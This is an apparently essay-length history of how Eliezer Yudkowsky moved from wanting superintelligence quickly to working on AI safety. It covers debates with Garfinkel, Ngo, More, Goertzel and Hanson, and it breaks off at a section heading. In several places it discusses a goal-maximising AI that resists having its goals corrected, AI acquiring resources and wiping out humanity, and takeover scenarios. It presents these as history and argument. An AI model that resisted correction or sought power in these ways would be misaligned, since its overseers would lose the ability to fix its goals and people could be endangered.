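The old dates came up again in 2022, when Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought this was frightening people more than the arguments justified, partly because so many of them trusted Yudkowsky's judgement. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had long thought about the subject.

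Garfinkel's clearest examples came from around 2000. In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would almost certainly be deliberately misused. The Singularity Institute expected its own AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Flare was described in its 2001 documentation as a language that would solve problems no other language realistically could. Garfinkel also cited later disputes, including a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement setting off an intelligence explosion with little computing power. Progress since then has taken huge amounts of computing power and data, both of which Hanson argued at the time that Yudkowsky was underrating. Garfinkel acknowledged that Hanson had not foreseen deep learning, the method behind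 that progress, and that Hanson had praised an AI project that turned out to be a dead end.

Garfinkel called his own selection cherry-picked and said that a complete survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He granted that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the earliest forecasts. But he considered the nanotechnology case too similar to the current one to ignore, because both times Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon destroy humanity. Garfinkel also objected that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he focused on having overlooked the danger of AI and said little about getting the dates wrong.

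The researcher Richard Ngo answered that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong measure. Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had been among the first to take a very hard problem seriously, and that anyone who makes large claims in a new field will get some of them wrong, while most people with spotless records have made no such claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but proposed to correct for it and keep listening, because trusting other thinkers is mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention. Garfinkel replied that he did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but that whether to adopt his probabilities was a separate question. By 2022, he said, the people concerned already took the risk from AI seriously and needed to know whether it was nearer 5 per cent or 99.

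A newcomer deciding which arguments to read gets good advice from Ngo, while one deciding how frightened to be, or how to divide money between AI and pandemic prevention, needs Garfinkel's warning. Neither settles whether Yudkowsky's later arguments for fearing AI are correct. Those have to be judged on their own merits, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about nanotechnology and right about AI.

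Yudkowsky's defenders also point out that he was very young when he made the forecasts and has since disowned them. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In a later dialogue about "a certain teenaged futurist", he quoted the March 1999 forecast and said in his defence that hardly anybody at the time was attaching probabilities to predictions. That is a fair excuse for the two dates he gave without probabilities in March 1999, but not for the Plan, in which he did attach probabilities to the arrival of nanotechnology across a range of eighteen years. The range ended in 2020 without the technology having arrived, and his probability curve had implied about a one-in-forty chance of that outcome.

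## What turned Yudkowsky from speed to safety?

The plan to build a superintelligence quickly depended on the forecast about nanotechnology and also on a belief about ethics. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky thought that a mind far more intelligent than any human would be far more moral, so its builders would not have to give it good aims. He gave up this belief between 2000 and 2002, and in September 2008 he described the change in a series of autobiographical posts. He wrote the posts to teach readers how to reason and relied largely on memory, but much of his writing from the 1990s survives and can be used to check them.

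### Superintelligence and supermorality

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced his earlier belief that a superintelligence would be moral to his upbringing. His parents liked to tell him that experience and maturity counted for more than intelligence, and he concluded that anyone who played intelligence down had not understood it. When someone later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as another attempt to play intelligence down. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by thinking, and that nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, so superintelligence would bring "supermorality".

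The chimpanzee example shows that some moral ideas take intelligence to grasp, but not that grasping them makes anyone good. A competent swindler understands the prisoner's dilemma very well and still cheats people.

In January 1999 Yudkowsky gave the Extropians list a more philosophical version, which he called Externalism. Its first rule was that morality exists outside human minds, so "what should I do now" is the same kind of question as how much a particle weighs. The second was that nobody knows the answer yet, and whatever people say about it is a guess. The third was that the answer is probably as strange as quantum physics, because human instincts have no influence on it. He wrote that he had no idea what the answer was and was building superintelligences to find out.

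Externalism is a form of moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. If it is correct, a mind that is better at discovering facts should also be better at discovering what is right. But the plan would work only if the machine also acted on what it discovered, and Yudkowsky built this requirement into his definition of "objective morality". In another message that month, he wrote that he meant by the term an unknown object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". Under this definition, a superintelligence that objective morality didn't motivate would be a contradiction, but the definition can't guarantee that such an object exists.

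Bostrom had pointed to the gap a month earlier, in an exchange preserved in a reply by Yudkowsky (1998). He observed that some very intelligent people are wicked. He was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise good and bad, but he treated whether it would care as a separate question. He therefore wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, based on a morality that placed great value on human survival.

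Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the builders got the values wrong, he thought, a machine with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive for trillions of years, forbidden to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He expected errors in the starting values either to cancel out, so that the machine reached the correct answers anyway, or to grow until the result was worse than death. He wanted the builders to make the machine look for correct answers rather than supply the answers themselves. He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans, since morality might require something else.

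Yudkowsky was right to worry about badly chosen values, and he kept that worry when he changed sides. But he had wrongly supposed that a machine without chosen values would do better. He admitted that he could only "hope and pray" that the machine would reach the right answers.

### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky knew that there might be no objective morality to find, but in 1997 he persuaded himself that this didn't matter. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs his argument. If life has a meaning, humans have argued about it for so long that they probably need a superintelligence to discover it. If life has none, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else.

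| | Build a superintelligence | Do not build one |
|---|---|---|
| Life has a meaning that binds every mind | The machine discovers the meaning and serves it | Humans go on arguing about it |
| Life has no meaning | Nothing is better or worse than anything else | Nothing is better or worse than anything else |

The reasoning uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *G* the gain from having a machine that serves it. If life has no meaning, the gain is zero, so the expected advantage of building the machine is *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pG*. This is positive for any *p* above zero, so the argument doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

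The table also rules out moral objections from people who fear that the machine will exterminate humanity. If extermination is the right thing to do, they have no moral grounds to oppose it, and if nothing is right, they have no moral grounds to oppose anything.

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) confirms that he argued this way at the time. He gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless, and expected that a superintelligence that became certain of this would fall idle. He did not worry about this possibility because it "cancels out" when one decides where to put one's effort.

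In 2008 he identified two mistakes. The first was thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none. The row for a meaningless life cancels only if its outcomes are equal, and it would cancel just as well if each were worth 100. The absence of a cosmic meaning doesn't make the outcomes equal to the people involved, most of whom would still rather live than die. The second mistake was assuming, without noticing, that whatever humans mean by "right" must compel any mind at all. Someone who drops this assumption has to add a row for the case where it is false, and it is then natural to add the option of trying to solve the problem.

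| | Build the first design that works | Build nothing | Take longer, and build a design that respects human wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has a meaning that binds every mind | The machine discovers the meaning and serves it | Humans go on arguing about it | The machine discovers the meaning and serves it, but later |
| Nothing matters, even to humans | No difference | No difference | No difference |
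| Human values matter to humans but compel no other mind | The machine pursues something else, and people may lose everything they value | People keep what they have | People keep what they have and gain the machine's help, but later |

Let *q* be the probability that human values compel only humans, and *L* the loss if a machine that does not share them takes over. The advantage of building the first design that works over building nothing is now *pG* − *qL*, and nobody can tell whether that is positive or negative without estimating all four numbers. The 1997 argument was attractive because it needed no estimates, but it does need them if *q* is above zero.

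Haste looks worse when compared with the slower project. If a universal meaning exists, the two projects do equally well apart from the delay, but if it doesn't, only the slower one protects people. Waiting is therefore worthwhile whenever *qL* exceeds the harm done by the delay. Suppose one counts only the six billion people alive in 2000, and some 55 million deaths a year that an earlier machine might have prevented. A chance of slightly under 1 per cent that the hasty machine kills everyone is then enough to justify waiting a year, provided that the year's work removes the danger. A forecast that everyone will soon die in a nanotechnological war makes delay far more harmful and can make haste the better choice again, so after 1997 anyone defending speed had to defend that forecast.

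Philosophers since Hume have objected that no "ought" follows from premises that contain no "ought", so a machine could not derive its purpose from pure logic. Yudkowsky replied that the same kind of argument would prove that nothing exists, because every cause needs an earlier cause. Since things do exist, he reasoned, such puzzles must have solutions that human minds cannot conceive. He grouped morality with consciousness and the existence of the universe as problems that only a superintelligence could solve. In 2008 he considered this his deeper mistake, because he had taken something that confused him, assumed that someone cleverer would resolve it, and made plans that would be fatal if that didn't happen.

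### A doubt about a donor

In 2000, Yudkowsky thought of a possibility his reasoning had left out. As he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he first asked himself whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. From his premises, he could quickly answer that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect anyone's preferences either.

Yudkowsky kept thinking because he disliked the idea of people fighting over the Singularity. He had believed his plan was in everyone's interest, since the machine would do what was right. But people who wanted to survive regardless of what was right had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wish. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably prefer not to die even in a meaningless universe, and Yudkowsky felt he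 owed it to a donor to do the work the donor thought he was doing.

He therefore decided that the machine needed a fallback morality, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic. At first he thought he was fixing a small flaw in an otherwise sound theory. But he now had to ask, for the first time, how anyone would write a morality into a machine, and he later considered that question far more important than his reasons for asking it.

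### *Creating Friendly AI*

The work led to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of nearly book length that the Singularity Institute released on 15 June 2001. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean that systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. Goertzel and Drexler both endorsed the document. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a machine that improves itself will outgrow such a safeguard. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force.

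The design gives the machine one top-level goal, Friendliness, and all its other goals serve that one. Its own survival, for instance, matters only insofar as it lets the machine help people. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so a machine that nobody built to be selfish would have no interests of its own to set against humanity's. He thought that people who imagined robots rebelling were projecting human politics onto machines.

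The harder problem was what to do if the programmers described Friendliness wrongly. An ordinary goal-seeking machine would not let them correct the description. Suppose it maximises *U*, and its programmers propose to make it maximise *V* instead. The machine evaluates the proposal by *U*, predicts that the change would lead to less *U*, and resists. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, recalled that this was among the first things he had noticed. He needed a goal that people could correct, in a machine that would keep it correctable when it rewrote itself.

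His solution was to make the machine uncertain about its own goal. It would treat what the programmers told it as evidence about Friendliness, and if their statements contradicted each other, it would conclude that some of the evidence was bad. He called this external reference semantics. He added causal validity semantics, under which the machine would also examine how it had come to have its goals. If it found that a goal existed only because somebody had mistyped a line, it would give the goal up, since nobody had intended it. By Yudkowsky's standard, a perfect Friendly AI would act rightly even if one programmer had the wrong idea of Friendliness, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them had.

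To explain how this could be possible, he imagined a planet with two parties, the Dexters, who insist on driving on the right, and the Sinisters, who insist on the left. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A machine that understood this could find out which side was safer and serve that shared purpose, whichever party had programmed it. The example works because the parties disagree only about a fact. Where people disagree about what they ultimately want, the machine needs some other way to decide who has made a mistake. It also needs to know what the programmers' statements are evidence of, and if the programmers get that wrong, more evidence will only make its errors worse.

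Yudkowsky was still in a hurry, and the institute would begin writing code as soon as it had the money. In the chapter on policy, he marked regulation and the relinquishment of AI with a minus sign, and selective support for particular projects with a plus. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, explained that he had thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20 per cent chance, without having to start again. Instead, he repeated the familiar arguments that governments cannot usefully ban a technology.

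The design probably made building it quickly look safer than it was, because developers who expect a machine to find and correct their errors have less reason to spend years looking for those errors themselves.

### Optimisation processes and the orthogonality thesis

In 2001 Yudkowsky still did not know whether a superintelligence could devote itself to something worthless, such as filling the universe with paperclips. He had an argument that it could not, which did not depend on his moral realism. In a February 1999 message, he had expressly set objective morality aside and argued that goals are peculiar to human minds. He claimed that an AI could start without goals, that superintelligences probably had none, and that they would pay little attention to any their builders gave them. If he was right, a programmer could not give an AI a lasting purpose, whether stupid or kind.

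Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, described how he came to see that he had been wrong. In 2002 he published a draft paper on human intelligence that contrasted the foresight of minds with the blindness of natural selection. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his idea of an AI was too close to a human being. Yudkowsky replied that engineers probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it well enough.

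Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story whose plot involved a physical effect that worked backwards in time to make a certain outcome happen. Like a mind or natural selection, the effect made some futures far more likely than others, though it did not think and had not evolved. He looked for what the three had in common and called it an optimisation process: something that squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An intelligent machine does this by predicting the result of each action open to it, ranking the results, and taking the action that leads to the best one. The predictions do not determine the ranking, so the same machinery could steer towards any outcome. This holds whether or not the program has a part labelled "goal", as long as the machine reliably brings about some outcomes in preference to others.

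Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out the human species for nothing. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as unused stores of energy and computers with no programs to run. He didn't explain this in detail, but the likely reason is that a machine designed to pursue an unknown meaning will first collect resources useful for pursuing any meaning. In 1998 he had expected the machine to become idle once it was certain that no meaning existed, but if it never became completely certain, it would keep collecting.

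Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a mind pursues for its own sake. The simplest argument for it is that reversing the ranking in a machine that ranks outcomes would leave it able to predict and plan just as well, but it would then work toward the opposite result.

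A moral realist can reply that the altered machine is missing some knowledge. Someone who has felt agony needs no further reason to want it to stop. If moral knowledge is generally like this, nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong and remain indifferent to it. A machine that calmly tortures people has therefore failed to understand a fact, and its intelligence is defective to that extent. Yudkowsky had once been drawn to a similar idea, and thought the feeling of pleasure was one of the best candidates for something desirable in itself.

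This is a respectable position in ethics, but it gives people little protection. To overpower humanity, a machine has to predict what people in pain will do, which it can do without being moved to relieve their pain. If full understanding requires being moved, a machine could overpower humanity without full understanding. The realist can refuse to call such a machine superintelligent, but that would not protect anyone from it. In practice, the motive might still develop along with the ability to reason, but this is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky's 1997 plan needed it to be a certainty.

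The orthogonality thesis describes which minds are possible, but not how likely a real project is to produce a bad one. To conclude that superintelligence kills everyone by default, Yudkowsky also had to argue that people could live with only a tiny fraction of possible goals, and that builders who do not know how to give a system such goals will end up giving it others. His own 1997 design illustrates this only partly, since it was never more than a proposal.

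In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated his realisation to late 2002 and said that he then decided to stop. He would say "I'm not ready" and write no code until he was certain it was safe, which was embarrassing in a field where people respected programs and promises of programs. Until then, he had compared himself with rival projects and reasoned that a careful team should hurry because careless ones might finish first. He now thought this comparison irrelevant, because even the most careful team might not be careful enough. The argument is correct about the danger of one's own machine, but waiting does not stop a rival, whose mistake may kill the careful team too.

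### What *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* changed

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a new proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. It addressed only one of the three parts into which he divided the problem, choosing something good for the machine to do. The builders also had to keep a goal fixed while the machine rewrote itself, which he considered relatively straightforward in theory. The hard part was finding a way to specify any goal at all without automatically wiping out humanity. A machine trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces, though Yudkowsky and the researcher Bill Hibbard disagreed about whether it would.

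Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would not think that handing him box A was much help. Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's decision from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. He extended this idea to all of humanity, proposing that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together", and should act where these wishes agree. He called the result coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

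Yudkowsky proposed three measures to help the machine judge how far to trust its own extrapolation of people's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone will want a banana only if he hasn't got one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The machine would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if the wishes proved too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

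Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to run only at the beginning. Its main task was to work out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different machine, a set of laws or nothing. CEV served the same purpose as the error correction in *Creating Friendly AI*, but humanity's extrapolated wishes now determined what counted as an error. If a moral argument is so clear that anyone with an open mind must accept it, the extrapolated people would accept it and the machine would act on it. If there is no such argument, human values still count, a possibility the 1997 argument left out. CEV gives no weight to a moral truth that humans would reject however much they learned, though a few years earlier Yudkowsky would have followed such a truth whatever the consequences.

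Yudkowsky did not claim to have a design. He wrote that the essay had become partly obsolete within two days and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He was not sure that extrapolation would bring out the best in people. He acknowledged that the programmers would still choose the starting point and that different choices might lead to different results. The promised safe shutdown also depended on a solution to the hard part, which he did not yet have.

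The essay also shows how much his view of progress had changed. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) had cited the doubling of computing power as a sign that machines would soon approach the human brain and that people might live to see the purpose of existence. In 2004 he wrote that the same doubling made it easier every year for people to destroy humanity by blind experiment, and did not help Friendly AI at all. He would not trust a design until he saw that it worked. The institute kept to this view. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing later for the institute on machine ethics, warned that a self-improving AI whose goals differed from humanity's could be disastrous, and discussed giving the AI the right goals before it grew too powerful to control.

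### Dates and memory

Yudkowsky's turn to safety began with a first doubt in 2000, and by his own account he abandoned haste in late 2002. He has elsewhere called anything he wrote in 2002 or 2003 doubtful evidence of his present views, so it is also defensible to date the completed change to about 2003. Encyclopaedias tend to date the Singularity Institute's turn to safety to 2005, when it began to operate in Silicon Valley and concentrated on identifying and managing the risks of AI. That date is reasonable for the institute's new public role but several years too late for the ideas, because it had been publishing on how to make AI safe since 2001.

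Yudkowsky himself warned readers not to rely on his memory for such details. He could not bear to reread his old writing, was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and had already accepted one correction from people who were there. A commenter on the original version of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted a message dated 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that nobody would pay for it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The commenter asked whether he had written this before or after his great realisation, and the text fits either. In the later book edition, editors replaced "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion" in places and had the young Yudkowsky talk about MIRI in 2001, twelve years before the institute took that name.

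The old documents support Yudkowsky's account on the main point. They show that he believed in an objective morality that would motivate superintelligences, and that he set aside the possibility that life is meaningless as irrelevant. His 2004 essay, written only two years after the break, contains a shorter version of the same story, in which he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and admitted the problem at twenty. That matches the date of 2000 for his first doubt. In the posts he also recalls giving up the idea of open-source development, and the notes he added to the Plan confirm it.

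The posts are less accurate about his earlier view of the danger. In 2008 he recalled having treated any movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". Yet in March 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that how the Powers would treat humanity was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He accepted those odds because he thought every other route to a happy outcome was much less likely to succeed. In the same message he discussed whether superintelligences might keep humans alive for some logical reason, and said that if they did he would kill himself to free his share of the resources, unless even that might do harm. He understood that the machine might exterminate people but did not yet think this would necessarily be bad, a distinction missing from his 2008 description.

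Yudkowsky's discovery was also less solitary than it appears in the posts. Bostrom had told him in 1998 that knowing what is good is different from caring about it. In March 1999 Yudkowsky asked den Otter whether he was absolutely certain that morality was subjective, and den Otter replied, "Probably, but who cares?" Whatever the truth about morality, den Otter preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of posthuman gods. He had described the row missing from the 1997 table a year before Yudkowsky thought of it himself. Neither man persuaded Yudkowsky. He began to change his mind when he felt responsible to Atkins, and finished only after two years of trying to work out how to put a goal into a machine.

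## Which singularitarians rejected the turn, and on what grounds?

By about 2003 Yudkowsky believed that the first superintelligence would kill everyone unless its builders had already solved the very hard problem of making it safe. His case for waiting rested on four claims. A machine that improves itself will pass human ability suddenly, leaving no time for corrections. It will be indifferent to people by default. Engineers can design a safe one in advance, so waiting has a purpose. And human survival matters more than anything else the machine might achieve. Over the next decade several people in or near the same circle rejected his conclusion, though they disagreed about which of these claims was wrong.

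### Max More and the cost of not acting

Max More, the founder of the Extropians, objected to the idea that caution is automatically safe. He was criticizing the precautionary principle, a rule found in many environmental treaties. In its stronger versions, authorities should restrict an activity that may do harm even before scientists have established how, and anyone who wants to go ahead must prove that it is safe. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), More's alternative took shape at a summit the Extropy Institute held in February 2004.

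In *The Proactionary Principle*, More started from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity", and derived seven rules from it. Under these rules, anyone who wants to restrict a technology must make the case for doing so. People should judge risks by the available science, allowing for common errors of reasoning, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should treat natural and technological risks alike, and count what they would lose by giving up a technology. He allowed restrictions only against harms that are fairly likely and severe, and only in proportion to those harms. His last rule puts threats to human and other intelligent life before threats to other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible threats before temporary ones. A later version adds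 that decision-makers should revisit a restriction once conditions may have changed.

More mainly objected that supporters of the precautionary principle compare the worst outcome of a new technology with an imaginary world in which refraining does no harm. But infection, hunger and ageing are already killing people, and when a rule delays a cure, people die whom the cure would have saved. Rules that hold back the economy also make people poorer, and poorer people are less healthy. Had earlier generations applied the principle widely, he argued, there would be no electricity, X-rays or chlorinated water. The writer Kevin Kelly, who took up More's idea on his blog, The Technium, added that the harm from forgoing a technology may become visible only over time.

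Yudkowsky agreed that doing nothing causes harm. In a December 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he wrote that someone with unlimited power who chose not to use it would be leaving the sick ill and the poor in poverty, but that anyone who refrained for fear of destroying the world had decided correctly. In another post he wrote that serious AI researchers are those who understand that one misstep could be fatal. Max More thought people should learn by acting. That works for his own examples, pesticides and genetically modified crops, because someone survives to correct the mistake.

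More's rules conflict on a danger like superintelligence. He told people to prefer the measure with the highest expected value and to give irreversible harms priority, and both rules favour taking the danger seriously. He also told them to put proven threats before hypothetical ones, which favours ignoring it. If one programme would certainly save a million lives and another would remove a 1 per cent chance that six billion people die, the second would save sixty million lives on average, yet the rule about proven threats favours the first. Expected value already accounts for uncertainty, so also preferring certain threats discounts the unlikely disaster twice. Some readers liked the principle for this reason. A writer at Econlib (2007), who had already defended "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters", picked out the rule about proven threats as one of the best.

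### Ben Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel had a personal stake in the dispute because he was trying to build a general AI. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build one. He took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute later dropped the project, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. When he wrote about OpenCog on his blog in 2010, people influenced by the institute told him that success would kill everybody and that they hoped he would fail.

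Goertzel (2010) replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He used "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who advances towards general AI without a provably safe design is "highly likely" to end the human race. He agreed that AI might do so, but he had found no clear argument that it probably would, so he assembled one from what the institute's supporters had told him. In the full essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published, he judges each part of that argument. A "hard takeoff" is a machine's very rapid rise through self-improvement.

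| Premise | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans | Plausible, but wide intelligence might bring some fellow feeling with it |
| Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values would soon lose them | Doubtful: human values have changed throughout history, take many forms and seem fairly robust |
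| A hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could not stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before a machine has plainly matched a highly intelligent human, and the approach to that level will be gradual |
| A hard takeoff from a design without a safety proof will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist | Unknown: it depends on features of the machine that experiments will reveal |

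The institute replied in 2012 through its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said that Anna Salamon, who worked with the institute, had told his students at Rutgers University that superhuman AI without a theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a machine kindly goals and a roughly human way of thinking, then raise it among people. By his account, she fell back on the point that some risk remained, as several of her colleagues had over the years. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He promised to work through the arguments and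 write them up for whatever he still believed.

They also disagreed about goals. Goertzel doubted that a mind far beyond the human level would devote itself to turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse, a goal he called stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser, who held that intelligence can serve almost any goal, replied that this one was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel's better argument was that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computing, so real minds will do much of their work in other ways and may drift from the goals they began with. But a machine that abandoned the Mickey Mouse goal would not necessarily come to care about people, and one that started out kind could drift too.

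Goertzel showed that the institute had not justified the words "highly likely". That alone does not justify going ahead. If there is a one in five chance of a hard takeoff, and then a one in five chance that the resulting machine destroys humanity, the combined risk is 4 per cent. On the figures for 2000, a risk of slightly under 1 per cent was enough to justify a year's delay if the year's work removed the danger.

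Goertzel's most important objection was to this proviso, because he doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe in advance. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which may change, and nobody knows how to turn an everyday idea such as "friendly" into a precise statement to prove. He also expected any intelligent system that ran on affordable computers to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. If he was right, theorists could work for decades without making anybody safer. He proposed instead to build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and laboratory helpers, study their behaviour, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then choose to continue, pause, or build an "AI Nanny" to keep dangerous technologies under control.

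In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that testing cannot guarantee that a machine has acquired the values its makers intended. A weak machine depends on people and may please them whatever its values are, so good behavior in an artificial toddler is little evidence of how the adult will behave. This is a serious problem for Goertzel's plan, but it does not show that theory alone would do better. Experiments with weak machines can still reveal some faults, even though they can't rule out others.

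Goertzel worried more about malicious people using early AI than about hard takeoffs, and he expected advanced AI to cure diseases and help people manage other dangerous technologies. One commenter had compared building an AI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered, half joking, that anyone who held back beneficial AI out of speculative fear was killing his grandmother. Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had cited his own four grandparents as a reason to hurry.

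### Robin Hanson and the runaway project

Robin Hanson had doubted the intelligence explosion since 1998. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued about it in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. Hanson objected mainly to the idea that a single project could produce extremely rapid growth on its own and leave everybody else behind. Speed was a lesser issue, since he himself guessed that the next great economic change would let the world's output double every week to month, instead of every decade or more.

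Whether one project could take over the world depends on how well it keeps its growth local, rather than letting its improvements spread to others. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity and doubles its own every week, while everyone else takes four weeks. Each week it gains three quarters of a doubling on the rest. A million is about twenty doublings, so the project draws level after some 27 weeks and dominates soon afterwards. But if others buy, copy or steal its improvements and also double every week, its share remains a millionth however fast the world grows.

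Hanson argued from economic history, counting three great increases in the speed of growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry had produced many winners, which he attributed mainly to how easily information leaked between groups. He also described the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should build computer tools and use them to build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's group showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. The group had a long lead in perhaps the most powerful technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

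Yudkowsky argued from the history of life. Natural selection produced cats and people, but they hardly changed how natural selection works. In the same way, humans have built up science with much the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the mind making the improvements, whereas Engelbart's tools had never improved Engelbart's own brain. Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's old objection that each improvement may be harder than the last. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet only humans build spacecraft. The steps between the two had not taken exponentially more time to evolve, so he saw no sign that returns diminish before the human level. He thought there was also plenty of room for improvement above that level, because people reason so wastefully.

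Hanson was not convinced. He said that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't teach anyone how to build a car, and that a machine free to rewrite itself might not know which changes would help. He also tested Yudkowsky's view against history. If improvements to thinking itself matter most, he argued, writing and science should have caused the great changes, but few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for the crops. Yudkowsky admitted that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation.

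Hanson estimated that a machine going from unimportance to world domination in a week would need about sixty doublings, or one roughly every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that this misstated his view. He expected that some years of work would bring the machine to a critical point, and that it would then improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could build nanotechnology. His argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years instead of a week.

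Neither kind of history includes a machine that designs its successors. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a later critique, compares Hanson's method to judging whether a huge bomb dropped on New York would end humanity by looking at growth trends instead of working out what the bomb does. The comparison is unfair because nobody understands self-improving machines as well as physicists understand bombs. Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, while economists had spent decades checking their models of growth. Yudkowsky answered that they had checked those models only on humans. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky still described the growth of an intelligence explosion as an open problem.

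Later progress has depended on computing power and data, which supports Hanson's view, but it does not show what happens once machines do most of the research. Hanson's reliance on past trends has also misled him. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones, which now seems wrong.

Even if Hanson was right about how growth spreads, people might not be safe. He expected future machines to respect a legal system that protected humans, because violating it would endanger their own rights. Humans could then live on a tiny share of an enormously rich economy. Yudkowsky replied that AIs able to read one another's source code could easily agree to exclude humans. He also asked what would be good about a future in which almost nobody shared human values. Hanson expected values to keep changing, as they always had.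 He gave the example of simulated people who are only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them live on, an attitude he found understandable and not terrible. Yudkowsky wanted to protect the values themselves, so for him a peaceful and prosperous future could still be a disaster.

### Bill Hibbard and the smiling faces

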